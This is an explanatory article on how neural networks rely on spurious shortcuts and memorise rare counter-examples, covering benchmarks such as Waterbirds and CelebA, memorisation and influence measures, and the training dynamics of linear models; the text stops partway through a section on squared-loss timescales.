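# Memorising rare counter-examples and relying on shortcuts during neural network training

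## Shortcuts, counter-examples and three ways to fit a biased dataset

A neural network learns to classify images or sentences by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels in a set of training examples. Often more than one feature of the input predicts the label. A *shortcut*, or spurious feature, predicts the label for most training examples but doesn't determine it, so it can fail on new data. The *core feature* determines the label and still predicts it when the shortcut fails. A *counter-example* is a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong label, and a *majority example* is one on which it gives the right label. Counter-examples are usually rare, but how a network handles them largely determines how it behaves when the shortcut fails.

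The usual example is a classifier for cows and camels. People photograph most cows on grass and most camels on sand, so the background is a shortcut and the animal's shape is the core feature. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this case as a thought experiment, in which a network that labels green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel" makes few training errors but fails on a cow at the beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a similar failure in a commercial image tagger. The tagger labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". In the paper's main experiment, a classifier of wild animals mislabelled 19% of images from camera locations seen in training and 41% of images from new locations.

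Suppose, as in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025), that 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A training set of 500 cows and 500 camels then holds 950 majority examples and 50 counter-examples (25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass). A network that classifies by background alone gets 950 images right and scores 95%. It would also score 95% on any test set with the same mix, so the shortcut can't be detected from either score.

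### The three outcomes

A network can end training on this dataset in one of three states, here in idealised form.

| What the network has learned | Training: majority examples | Training: counter-examples | Training: all | Test: majority examples | Test: counter-examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Shortcut plus memorised counter-examples | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
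| Rule based on the core feature | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Memorisation* here means fitting a training example using details peculiar to it, which does not generalise to unseen examples of the same kind. The memorising network still classifies by background, but it has added fifty exceptions. For example, it may recognise one cow on sand by a rock in the corner of the picture, which does not help it classify other cows on sand.

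The memorising network and the core-feature network have identical training scores in every group and differ only on new counter-examples. A developer whose test set contains few counter-examples, or who looks only at the average score, will hardly see the difference. In this example, the memorising network averages 95% and the core-feature network 100%, and the gap is smaller when counter-examples are rarer.

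### How standard training works

Training starts from a *loss*, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label. Classifiers usually output a probability for each class, and the common choice of loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. *Standard training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the network's weights θ (its adjustable numbers, or parameters) that make the average loss over all *n* training examples as small as possible:

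L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label and ℓ the loss on that one example. The method for finding such weights is *gradient descent*. Each step computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples, which is why the method carries the name stochastic gradient descent. An *epoch* is one pass through the training set, during which the network sees every example once.

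In the cows and camels example, a network that gives both animals a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.693. If it instead gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever animal the background suggests, the average loss falls to 0.199, even though the network uses no information about the animals themselves. About three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the fifty counter-examples, so fitting them would reduce the loss further. Memorising them and learning the shape of a cow both bring the loss close to zero, and at zero the training objective no longer favours either.

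Memorising training examples requires enough parameters. A network is *overparameterised* when it has enough to fit every training example exactly, as modern image and language networks generally do. *Regularisation* methods restrain this fit in the hope of better results on new data. A *weight penalty* (also L2 penalty or weight decay) adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss to keep the weights θ small, and a larger λ restrains them more. *Early stopping* ends training before the network fits the training set perfectly. *Dropout* sets randomly chosen parts of the network's internal signals to zero during training.

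### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide failures on some kinds of examples, so researchers split the data into *groups*. A group contains all examples that share one combination of label and shortcut value, so cows and camels on two backgrounds make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For the network that uses only backgrounds, worst-group accuracy is 0% and average accuracy is 95%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used this measure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* on three datasets that are common in the literature. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) still tests on all three.

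Waterbirds, an artificial dataset, is the closest to the cow and camel story. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (forest). The label is waterbird or landbird. The training set has 4,795 images, and 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears on land and on water equally often, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. The published average accuracies are therefore weighted by each group's share of the training set.

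In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the shortcut is gender. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, the smallest group. In MultiNLI, the task is to label whether a second sentence follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are correlated with the label "contradiction". The three labels, each with or without a negation word, make six groups. Of 206,175 training examples, 1,521 contain a negation even though the second sentence follows from the premise. The shortcut is more lopsided in these two datasets than in Waterbirds. A negation word is a good clue to the label, but its absence is a much weaker one, so there is no simple rule equivalent to "go by the background" in Waterbirds.

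Real networks come near each of the three outcomes. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds:

- After one epoch of standard training, its worst-group accuracy was 7.1% on the training set and 6.7% on the test set, with a test average of 93.8%. This is close to shortcut only.
- After 300 epochs it classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% on the test set, but its worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%. This is the memorising pattern.
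- With a strong weight penalty and an objective that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average (group DRO), it reached 97.5% on the worst group in training and 84.6% at test, much nearer to a rule based on the bird.

None of these is a pure case. A network that relied only on the background and a memorised list of exceptions would score 0% on new counter-examples, so one that scores 60.0% has evidently learned something about birds as well. The same standard training gave worst-group test accuracies of 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI, although training accuracy was 99.9% on both. Part of the shortfall on MultiNLI may be due to the difficulty of the task, since average test accuracy there was only 82.5%.

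Sagawa and colleagues also tried the worst-group objective without the extra regularisation. Once a network fits every training example, the objective has no loss left to reduce in any group. Worst-group test accuracy stayed at 41.1% on CelebA and rose by less than a percentage point on MultiNLI. They summarise this as no improvement, which slightly understates the result on Waterbirds, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9%.

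A network may also end training somewhere between these outcomes. You et al. report a Waterbirds network that correctly classified 47.8% of landbirds on water in training and 35.7% at test, and 69.6% and 57.0% of waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on both majority groups was above 96% in training and at test, with a drop of less than 1.5 points. The network had left many counter-examples unfitted, and the gap of about twelve points in each minority group suggests that it had memorised some of the others. This gap is only a rough guide to memorisation; memorisation scores, which are calculated for each example, are more exact.

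### Random labels, and patterns before noise

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed how much a network can memorise. The researchers replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. An image network with 1.65 million parameters fitted all of the random labels, though its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance level. With the true labels and no regularisation, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. Fitting the random labels required no change of settings and took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling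 of n examples with d input values each.

They then randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted everything, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, so the same network had learned the remaining pattern and memorised the noise. You and colleagues liken the counter-examples in a biased dataset to these corrupted labels, since a cow on sand looks like a mislabelled camel to a network that uses only the background. The analogy is limited, because a random label can only be memorised, whereas the label on a cow on sand is correct and a better rule would predict it. The random-label result therefore shows that a large network can memorise its training examples, but not whether it will do so when a rule is available.

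Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied the order in which networks learn patterns and memorise examples. They randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels and tracked accuracy on clean held-out images. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the noise. They also trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different starting points. With real data, many of the same examples were classified correctly (or incorrectly) nearly every time, whereas random examples differed much less in difficulty. They concluded that networks learn simple, shared patterns first and memorise afterwards. Regularisation, especially dropout, could limit the memorising of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

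Later work accepts both observations but disputes the explanation. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, agree that networks able to fit noise still generalise well. They object that the popular explanation, a built-in preference for simple solutions, lacks a theorem connecting a single solution's simplicity to its success on new data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, finds the result less puzzling, because a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, reproduces the noisy-label result. Wilson argues that decades-old bounds which weight solutions by prior preference already account for it. The dispute matters less for biased datasets than it might seem, since a preference for simple solutions could just as well favour one that relies on the background.

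*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that the 2017 experiments on the order of learning came without a rigorous explanation. Theory supplies one for deep linear networks, a simplified model that learns the strongest correlations between input and output first and noise late. Image generators show the same order. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained such models on faces and got good new images after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies of training images appeared only later, after a delay proportional to the size of the set.

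Networks tend to learn patterns before they memorise individual examples, but some tasks reverse this order. In *grokking*, which researchers study on small arithmetic problems, a network fits its training examples long before it can solve new ones. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats this as a race between a memorising process and a generalising process, each with its own timescale. On that view, a network learns patterns first only when the generalising process is faster.

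Memorising also involves more than filling a lookup table. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels still align their weights with the structure of the images, which can help later training on real labels. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that a network needed fewer passes over each randomly labelled example when the training set was larger. Arpit and colleagues had reported the opposite trend for noisy data, with a different kind of network, and the mechanism is still unknown. Memorising did not give networks a common rule. Twenty networks that had memorised the same random labels agreed on the training images but made confident, contradictory predictions on unseen images.

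In a biased dataset, the simple pattern that most examples share is the shortcut. If the usual order holds, the network learns the background first and fits the counter-examples later, along with any mislabelled examples. Stopping before that later stage helps when labels are wrong, because the network never fits the errors. But the counter-examples are correctly labelled, so stopping then leaves correct labels unfitted and produces something like the one-epoch Waterbirds network, with 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on its worst group.

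## How memorisation and shortcut reliance are measured

Worst-group accuracy shows that a network fails on some group, but not why. The Waterbirds network trained for one epoch had not fitted most of the waterbirds on land, whereas the one trained for 300 epochs had fitted them all. Telling these cases apart requires other measures, each of which can mislead.

To compare them, suppose two networks train on the 1,000 images of cows and camels described above. Both classify every training image correctly, including the 50 counter-examples, and both score 98% on new majority examples. On new counter-examples, network A scores 90% and network B scores 40%.

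### The train-test gap in each group

The simplest measure is a group's training accuracy minus its test accuracy. For counter-examples, the gap is 100 − 90 = 10 points in network A and 100 − 40 = 60 points in network B. For majority examples, it is 2 points in both. By this measure, most of what A learned about counter-examples carries over to new ones, while B fitted more than half of its training counter-examples using details specific to each image.

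Measuring the gap requires no extra training, only group labels for both sets and enough counter-examples in the test set. With 50 test counter-examples, B's 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

The gap is similarly uneven in real networks. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds with group DRO and a strong weight penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, found a large gap for blond men in CelebA and interpreted it as memorisation, supporting this with a pruning test that finds the minimum number of neurons that must be removed to flip a prediction.

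The gap between training and test accuracy on a group can be small because the network fails on that group in both. The one-epoch Waterbirds network, for example, had a gap of only 0.4 points on its worst group. An early-stopped CelebA network did better on its worst group at test (25.0%) than in training (14.2%). The gap is therefore useful only alongside the training accuracy, since a network can't have memorised the labels it still gets wrong.

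### Test sets where the shortcut always fails

A reversed test set contains only counter-examples, so the shortcut always points to the wrong label. Chou and Hoang (2026) built one for a small arithmetic task in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. The input is five whole numbers from 0 to 19, the label is whether their sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. Chou and Hoang tested each network on 2,048 sequences where the shortcut and label agree and on 2,048 where they disagree. One-layer networks trained with a strong shortcut averaged 90% to 100% accuracy on the agreeing sequences and 1% to 20% on the others.

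An accuracy near zero is informative because a network can't reach it by knowing nothing. With two equally common labels, guessing gets about half the answers right. To get nearly all of them wrong, a network has to use something that points reliably to the wrong label, and in this test set the shortcut does exactly that. An accuracy near 50% has several possible explanations:

| How the network decides | Accuracy where the shortcut holds | Accuracy where it is reversed |
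|---|---|---|
| Always by the shortcut | 100% | 0% |
| By guessing | 50% | 50% |
| By the shortcut for half the inputs, by the core feature for the rest | 100% | 50% |
| Always by the core feature | 100% | 100% |

The difference between the two columns estimates how often a network uses the shortcut. Suppose a network follows the shortcut on a share *s* of inputs, follows the core feature on a share *c* and guesses on the remaining share *g*. Its accuracy is s + c + g/2 where the shortcut holds and c + g/2 where it is reversed, so the difference is *s*. This gives *s* = 98 − 90 = 8% for network A and 98 − 40 = 58% for network B. The estimate assumes that the two sets are equally hard apart from the shortcut.

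A reversed test set measures shortcut use but not memorisation, because a network that memorised all its counter-examples in training and one that ignored them can both score zero. Building the test set requires knowing the shortcut in advance, and a network that scores high may still rely on a different shortcut that the test set doesn't reverse. A program can generate number sequences or paste birds onto new backgrounds, but photographs of cows on beaches take longer to collect.

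The measured success rate also depends on the criterion for success. Chou and Hoang count a run as successful if it reaches 100% on the reversed set at any logged epoch. In one setting with a stronger weight penalty, 15 of 21 successful runs later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

### Hard groups and wrong labels

Network B's 40% could have causes other than a shortcut and memorised exceptions. The counter-examples may be hard to classify, for instance because photographers stood further away on beaches, so that B has to guess or rely on the scenery. The labels may also be wrong. If annotators had mislabelled 60% of the test counter-examples, a network with a perfect rule would score 40%. A large network can fit almost any labels in training, so either explanation is consistent with 100% training accuracy and a gap of 60 points.

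Rare labels also make shortcut reliance harder to measure. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men in CelebA's training set have blond hair. Because most women and most men are not blond, a network that used only gender would label everyone "not blond", including the blond women. Low accuracy on blond men therefore partly reflects how rare the "blond" label is.

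One way to narrow down the cause is to train again with the shortcut made less useful. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, train one network in the standard way and another with a loss that gives small groups more weight. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

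K = log [ P(labels | inputs, reweighted network) / P(labels | inputs, standard network) ]

A high K means that the shortcut causes much of the difficulty. If K is near or below zero, reweighting doesn't help and the difficulty probably has another cause. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, but −0.47 for NICO++, a set of object photographs in varied surroundings. The best method tested on NICO++ reached only 37.8% accuracy on the worst group, and the shortcut seems to have little to do with this. The best method on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++, so the two datasets don't measure the same ability.

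Computing K takes two training runs and requires group labels. A low K is weaker evidence than a high one. MultiNLI has a K of −0.15, yet group DRO raised its worst-group accuracy from 67.6% to 78.0% in experiments by Idrissi and colleagues. Bell and colleagues got almost the same K values with group DRO as with reweighting, so the choice of method doesn't explain why MultiNLI's K is low despite this gain.

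### The leave-one-out memorisation score

Gaps and reversed test sets describe whole groups. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure memorisation for a single training example *i* by comparing networks that trained with it and without it:

mem(i) = Pr[a network trained on S gives xᵢ the label yᵢ] − Pr[a network trained on S without i gives xᵢ the label yᵢ]

Here S is the training set, and the probabilities are taken over the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose every network trained on a certain image of a cow on sand labels it "cow", but only 10% of networks trained without it do. The image's score is then 0.9. A typical image of a cow on grass scores close to 0, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other cow images.

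An example left out of training is in effect a test example, so the average score over a group is close to the train-test gap. If both networks are typical of their training procedures, the average is about 0.10 for A's counter-examples and 0.60 for B's. Individual scores also show how much the examples in a group differ. B's average could come from 30 counter-examples that score 1 and 20 that score 0, or from 50 that each score 0.6.

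Exact scores require too much computation for most datasets. Estimating one example's score with a standard deviation of σ takes about 1/σ² training runs, so 50,000 images at σ = 0.1 would need five million runs. Feldman and Zhang instead train each network on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compare the networks trained on it with those trained without it, so each run contributes to all the scores. They still trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 for ImageNet.

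The images with high memorisation scores included both atypical examples and mislabelled ones, which the score can't distinguish. If the rest of the training set teaches a network to predict "camel" for anything on sand, a real cow on sand and a camel on sand mislabelled "cow" both score near 1.

An example with a high memorisation score can still help a model classify new data. Feldman and Zhang removed the memorised CIFAR-100 training images that had a clear effect on particular test images. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% overall, and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the affected test images. Fitting the removed images had helped the model classify a few visually similar ones, so the score measures more than memorisation in the strict sense.

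Low scores can mislead too. An example that the network never fits scores 0, because the network gets it wrong whether or not it is in the training set. Two nearly identical photographs of one cow on sand would also score about 0 if only one were left out at a time, because the network could learn the label from the other. If the scores were estimated from the 70% samples, each photograph would score about 0.3, because the other is missing from 30% of the training sets.

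### Cheaper estimates of self-influence

Self-influence is the effect of a training example on the network's prediction for that same example, and the leave-one-out score is one version of it. Some methods use less computation by estimating it from a few networks, but not every way of reducing computation works. Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, which cut training time by a factor of 720. They found 38 CIFAR-100 images with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

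Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, developed a more successful approximation. For each example, TRAK computes the gradient of the network's output, which describes how small changes to each weight would change that output. A random projection compresses each gradient to a short list of *k* numbers. TRAK then treats these lists as the inputs of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier for which a known formula approximates the effect of leaving an example out. In simplified form, self-influence is

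(1 − pᵢ) · φᵢᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, φᵢ is the compressed gradient of example *i* and Φ contains the compressed gradients of all examples. The second factor is large when few other examples have a similar gradient, as one would expect for a cow that the network recognises by a rock in the corner. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, use TRAK in this way to compare the groups in Waterbirds.

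TRAK needs only a handful of trained networks. In tests, it predicted the outputs of networks retrained on parts of the data as accurately as a method that trains thousands of networks, and it ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. Older influence estimates took similarly little compute but were much less accurate for neural networks.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that TRAK's approximation separates strong influences from weak ones but often gets the exact ranking wrong. The paper's main proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes overparameterised networks. The size of a score is also hard to interpret, because it depends on *k* and shrinks as the network's confidence rises. It is therefore safer to compare groups within one network than to compare networks. TRAK would probably separate the counter-examples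 from the majority more clearly in B than in A, but it wouldn't produce a number comparable to the 60-point gap.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that researchers also often confuse two questions about the influence of training examples. TRAK and other methods based on the idea of retraining estimate what would happen if someone trained again on different data. The other question is how much each example contributed to one finished network during the run that produced it, where examples seen late in training count for more.

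### Signals from the training run

Some measures need only one training run, provided the researcher records which examples the network classifies correctly after each epoch. The *learning epoch* is the first epoch at which the network classifies an example correctly. A *forgetting event* occurs when the network misclassifies an example it had previously classified correctly. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a measure that combines the two by counting the epochs in which the network classifies the example correctly. This count doesn't show whether an example was learned late or learned early and then forgotten for a while. In a run of 100 epochs, an example learned in epoch 60 and never forgotten has a count of 41, and so does one learned in epoch 1 and then forgotten for 59 epochs.

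According to *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025), Zhao and Triantafillou found that measures of how quickly and reliably a network learns an example correlate strongly with memorisation scores, but Feldman and Zhang don't consider forgetting directly related to their score. Slow learning and forgetting both show that an example was hard to fit, but not how the network eventually fitted it. For example, two networks might both fit their counter-examples around epoch 60, one because the core feature is slow to learn and the other because memorising takes time.

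*Gradient cosine similarity* measures whether majority examples and counter-examples pull the weights in the same direction. It compares the gradient of the loss on majority examples, g₁, with the gradient on counter-examples, g₂:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

The cosine similarity between the loss gradients on two sets of examples ranges from −1 to +1. At −1, a small gradient step that lowers the loss on one set raises it on the other. At 0, the step leaves the other set's loss almost unchanged, and at +1 it lowers the loss on both. Each measurement requires one extra pass over the two sets, as well as group labels to separate them.

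A rise in the cosine from −1 to 0 shows that the conflict has ended, but not that the network has learned a common rule. It may instead have memorised the counter-examples, fitting them through weights that the majority examples hardly use. In one setting that Chou and Hoang tested, the conflict disappeared in 28 of 30 runs, but the network learned the rule in none of the 30. The cosine is least informative at the end of training. By then, networks A and B fit all their examples, so both gradients are close to zero and their directions are mostly noise.

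### Why gains from different papers can't be compared

Papers on shortcuts usually report how much a new method improves on standard training, but the results they give for standard training vary. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy is 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues (2019) and 72.6% in Bayat and colleagues (2025). *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) had already reported 72.6%, so the difference doesn't reflect six years of progress. The standard-training results in the 2021 and 2025 papers are identical to the decimal on three of four datasets, although Bayat and colleagues say theirs come from their own implementation.

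Much of the variation probably comes from how researchers choose the settings and when to stop training. They usually make these choices using a *validation set*, a set of examples not used for training or testing.

| Paper | How the researchers chose settings and stopping point | Worst-group accuracy of standard training on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Standard regularisation, training until the network fits every image | 60.0% |
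| Bayat and colleagues | Validation set without group labels | 66.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, Bayat and colleagues | Worst-group accuracy on the validation set | 72.6% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Worst-group accuracy on the validation set, with 50 random settings and five runs of each | 85.5% |

The baselines have not converged since. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) puts standard training at about 75%.

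A new method that reached 80% would score 20 points above the lowest baseline in the table and 5.5 points below the highest. The gain reported for Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to training examples that a first network misclassified, also depended on the baseline. Liu and colleagues reported 86.7% for it on Waterbirds, 14.1 points above standard training. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned both methods themselves, Just Train Twice reached 85.6% and standard training reached 85.5%.

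A fair comparison of two methods gives them the same tuning effort and the same access to group labels. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, the worst-group accuracy of standard training fell by an average of 15.6 points across four datasets when the validation set had no group labels. A fair comparison also needs several runs of each method. In the same experiments, the results for Just Train Twice on CelebA had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, larger than many reported gains.

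## How long a shortcut lasts in a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the sum as its label. It is far simpler than a neural network, and the equations for its training can sometimes be solved exactly. These solutions show how quickly gradient descent learns a shortcut and how long the shortcut continues to influence the model's labels.

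### Four points and two weights

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, reduced the cow and camel problem to two numbers per example, a core feature and a shortcut. The label y is +1 or −1, and the core feature equals y. The shortcut equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, so p is the share of majority examples. There are only four possible inputs, one for each group.

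In this dataset, the core feature predicts the label perfectly, the shortcut doesn't, and both are equally simple. Earlier explanations of shortcut reliance therefore don't apply, because they assumed that the core feature is noisy or harder to learn than the shortcut. With unlimited training, gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution, which ignores the shortcut here. Nagarajan and colleagues wanted to know why a model trained for a finite time still uses the shortcut.

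Let *a* be the weight on the core feature and *b* the weight on the shortcut. The exponential loss on an example is e^(−y · output), which behaves much like cross-entropy once the model classifies most examples correctly. The product y · output is a + b for a majority example and a − b for a counter-example, so the average loss is

L = p · e^−(a+b) + (1 − p) · e^−(a−b)

Suppose both weights start at zero and gradient descent takes very small steps, so that time t runs continuously. Each weight then changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of L in that weight. Adding and subtracting the two rates gives two equations that don't depend on each other:

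d(a + b)/dt = 2p · e^−(a+b)

d(a − b)/dt = 2(1 − p) · e^−(a−b)

Their solutions are a + b = ln(1 + 2pt) and a − b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t), which give

a = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

b = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

As t grows, the shortcut weight b settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), while the core weight a keeps growing like ln t. With 90% majority examples, b approaches ½ ln 9, or about 1.10.

| Time t | Shortcut weight b | Core weight a | Ratio b/a |
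|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 2.02 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 4.12 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 8.70 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.10 | 13.30 | 0.083 |

Training ten thousand times longer, from t = 100 to t = 1,000,000, cuts the ratio to about a third of its earlier value. In practice, t is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate (the size of each step), so at a learning rate of 0.001, t = 1,000,000 corresponds to about a billion steps. With 95% majority examples, as in the cows and camels dataset, the ratio is 0.37 at t = 100 and 0.11 at t = 1,000,000.

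The shortcut weight never falls, so the shortcut loses influence only because the core weight outgrows it. The shortcut weight stops growing at b = ½ ln 9, where the gradients from majority examples and counter-examples cancel. Each counter-example then contributes a gradient nine times as large as a majority example's, but there are only a ninth as many counter-examples.

Even so, this model classifies all four points correctly as soon as training starts, because a − b is positive whenever t is above zero. It would therefore make no errors on a reversed test set with features of the same strength. But at t = 100, it mislabels a counter-example if the shortcut is about four times as strong as in training, or if the core feature is only about a quarter as strong, as it might be for a cow half hidden by a dune. At t = 1,000,000, the shortcut has to be about twelve times as strong.

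### Why the decay is so slow

At the start of training every example has the same loss, so each counts equally in the weight updates. The average pull on the shortcut weight is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9, compared with 1 on the core weight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe these early steps as absorbing the correlation between shortcut and label.

Later steps could dilute what the model learned early in training, but the gradients are much smaller by then. In this model, the core weight grows at a rate equal to the loss, which falls roughly as 1/t. The growth rate is about 1% of its initial value at t = 100 and about a millionth of it at t = 1,000,000.

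Majority examples outnumber counter-examples, an imbalance that Nagarajan and colleagues call a *statistical skew*. This imbalance alone slows the decay. With equal numbers of each, p is one half and b stays at zero throughout training. Oversampling the counter-examples has the same effect. When p is 0.9, drawing each counter-example nine times as often as each majority example removes the skew.

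They proved a more general bound for tasks with many core features. The core features must determine the label and have the same distribution in training and at test. The shortcut must take two values and, among examples with the same label, be independent of the core features. The proof also requires the core features to have the same distribution among counter-examples as among majority examples, which excludes *geometric skew*, a separate cause of shortcut reliance that affects the max-margin solution itself. For large enough t, the shortcut's contribution to the output, divided by that of the core features, then lies between

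C₁ · ln[(c + p) / (c + √(p(1 − p)))] / (M · ln(t + 1)) and C₂ · ln[p / (1 − p)] / ln(t + 1)

C₁ and C₂ are constants. M is the largest margin that the max-margin solution gives any training example, on a scale where the smallest is 1, and c depends on M and on the shortcut's scale. Both limits are zero when p is one half and shrink as 1/ln t. They are far apart for strong shortcuts, because the upper limit grows without bound as p approaches 1 while the lower one doesn't. The result therefore establishes the rate of decay but gives only a rough idea of its size.

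The paper also analyses the four-point dataset under logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. The shortcut weight settles at the same value, ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), although the published upper bound has this fraction upside down.

### Isolating the skew by duplicating images

Most real datasets combine statistical skew with other causes of reliance on shortcuts. To separate skew from these other causes, Nagarajan and colleagues built pairs of datasets that differ only in how often each image appears.

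For one pair they took 30,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and divided them into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They made two copies of each image and added an extra channel with all its pixels either on or off. The channel matched the label in one copy and not in the other. These 60,000 images formed the control set, in which the channel does not predict the label. For the skewed set, they repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others by ten to one, for a total of 330,000 images. Repeating an image adds no new point to separate, so the max-margin solution is the same for both sets.

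The other pair used 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and coloured lines in ten configurations, one for each class. The control set had 50,000 images and the skewed set 455,000.

In both tasks, the network trained on the skewed set was more vulnerable than the control network when the researchers changed the shortcut's strength or reversed its correlation with the label. So unequal numbers of examples can by themselves increase shortcut reliance in non-linear networks. They aren't the only cause, since the control network for CIFAR-10 was not fully robust either. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that its remaining vulnerability has to do with how neural networks learn representations.

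They also looked for the slow decay in data about people's habits and body weight. They trained a linear model to predict obesity, with the use of public transport as the shortcut. They again created the skew by duplicating examples, so that the majority made up 75% of one training set and 85% of another. Training ran for up to 10,000 epochs, far more than the model needed to fit every example. The relative weight on the shortcut shrank slowly, especially in the set with the larger majority.

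### Two timescales under squared loss

The logarithmic decay depends on the loss function. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solved a linear model trained on the squared loss, (y − output)², and found exponential convergence instead. The core feature still takes much longer to learn than the shortcut.

The inputs are d-dimensional points from two round clouds on opposite sides of the origin. The label depends on which side of a plane a point lies, and the direction perpendicular to this plane is the core feature. In the version with a shortcut, this direction leans slightly towards the centre of one cloud. Most points in that cloud therefore have the label +1 and most points in the other have −1, so knowing the cloud is enough to guess most labels. The counter-examples are the points with the rarer label in their cloud.

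The model trains online, which means that it sees each example once and never again. Time t is the number of examples seen divided by d. Let v be the squared distance of each cloud's centre from the origin, Δ the variance of each cloud in any one direction and η the learning rate. If the weights start near zero, their alignment with the shortcut direction is

M(t) = M∞ · (1 − e^(−η(v+Δ)t))

and their alignment with the core feature is

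R(t) = R∞ · (1 − e^(−ηΔt)) + k · (e^(−ηΔt) − e^(−η(v+Δ)t))

where M∞ and R∞ are the final values and k is a constant. The solution is exact as d goes to infinity, and a simulation with 1,000 dimensions matched it closely.

An exponential of this kind covers about 63% of the distance to its final value in one *timescale*, the inverse of its rate. The timescale is 1/(η(v + Δ)) for the shortcut and 1/(ηΔ) for the core feature. Jain and colleagues give an example with v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, in which the shortcut alone classifies 90% of the points correctly:

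- Shortcut: 1/(0.5 × 16.1) ≈ 0.12
- Core feature: 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20

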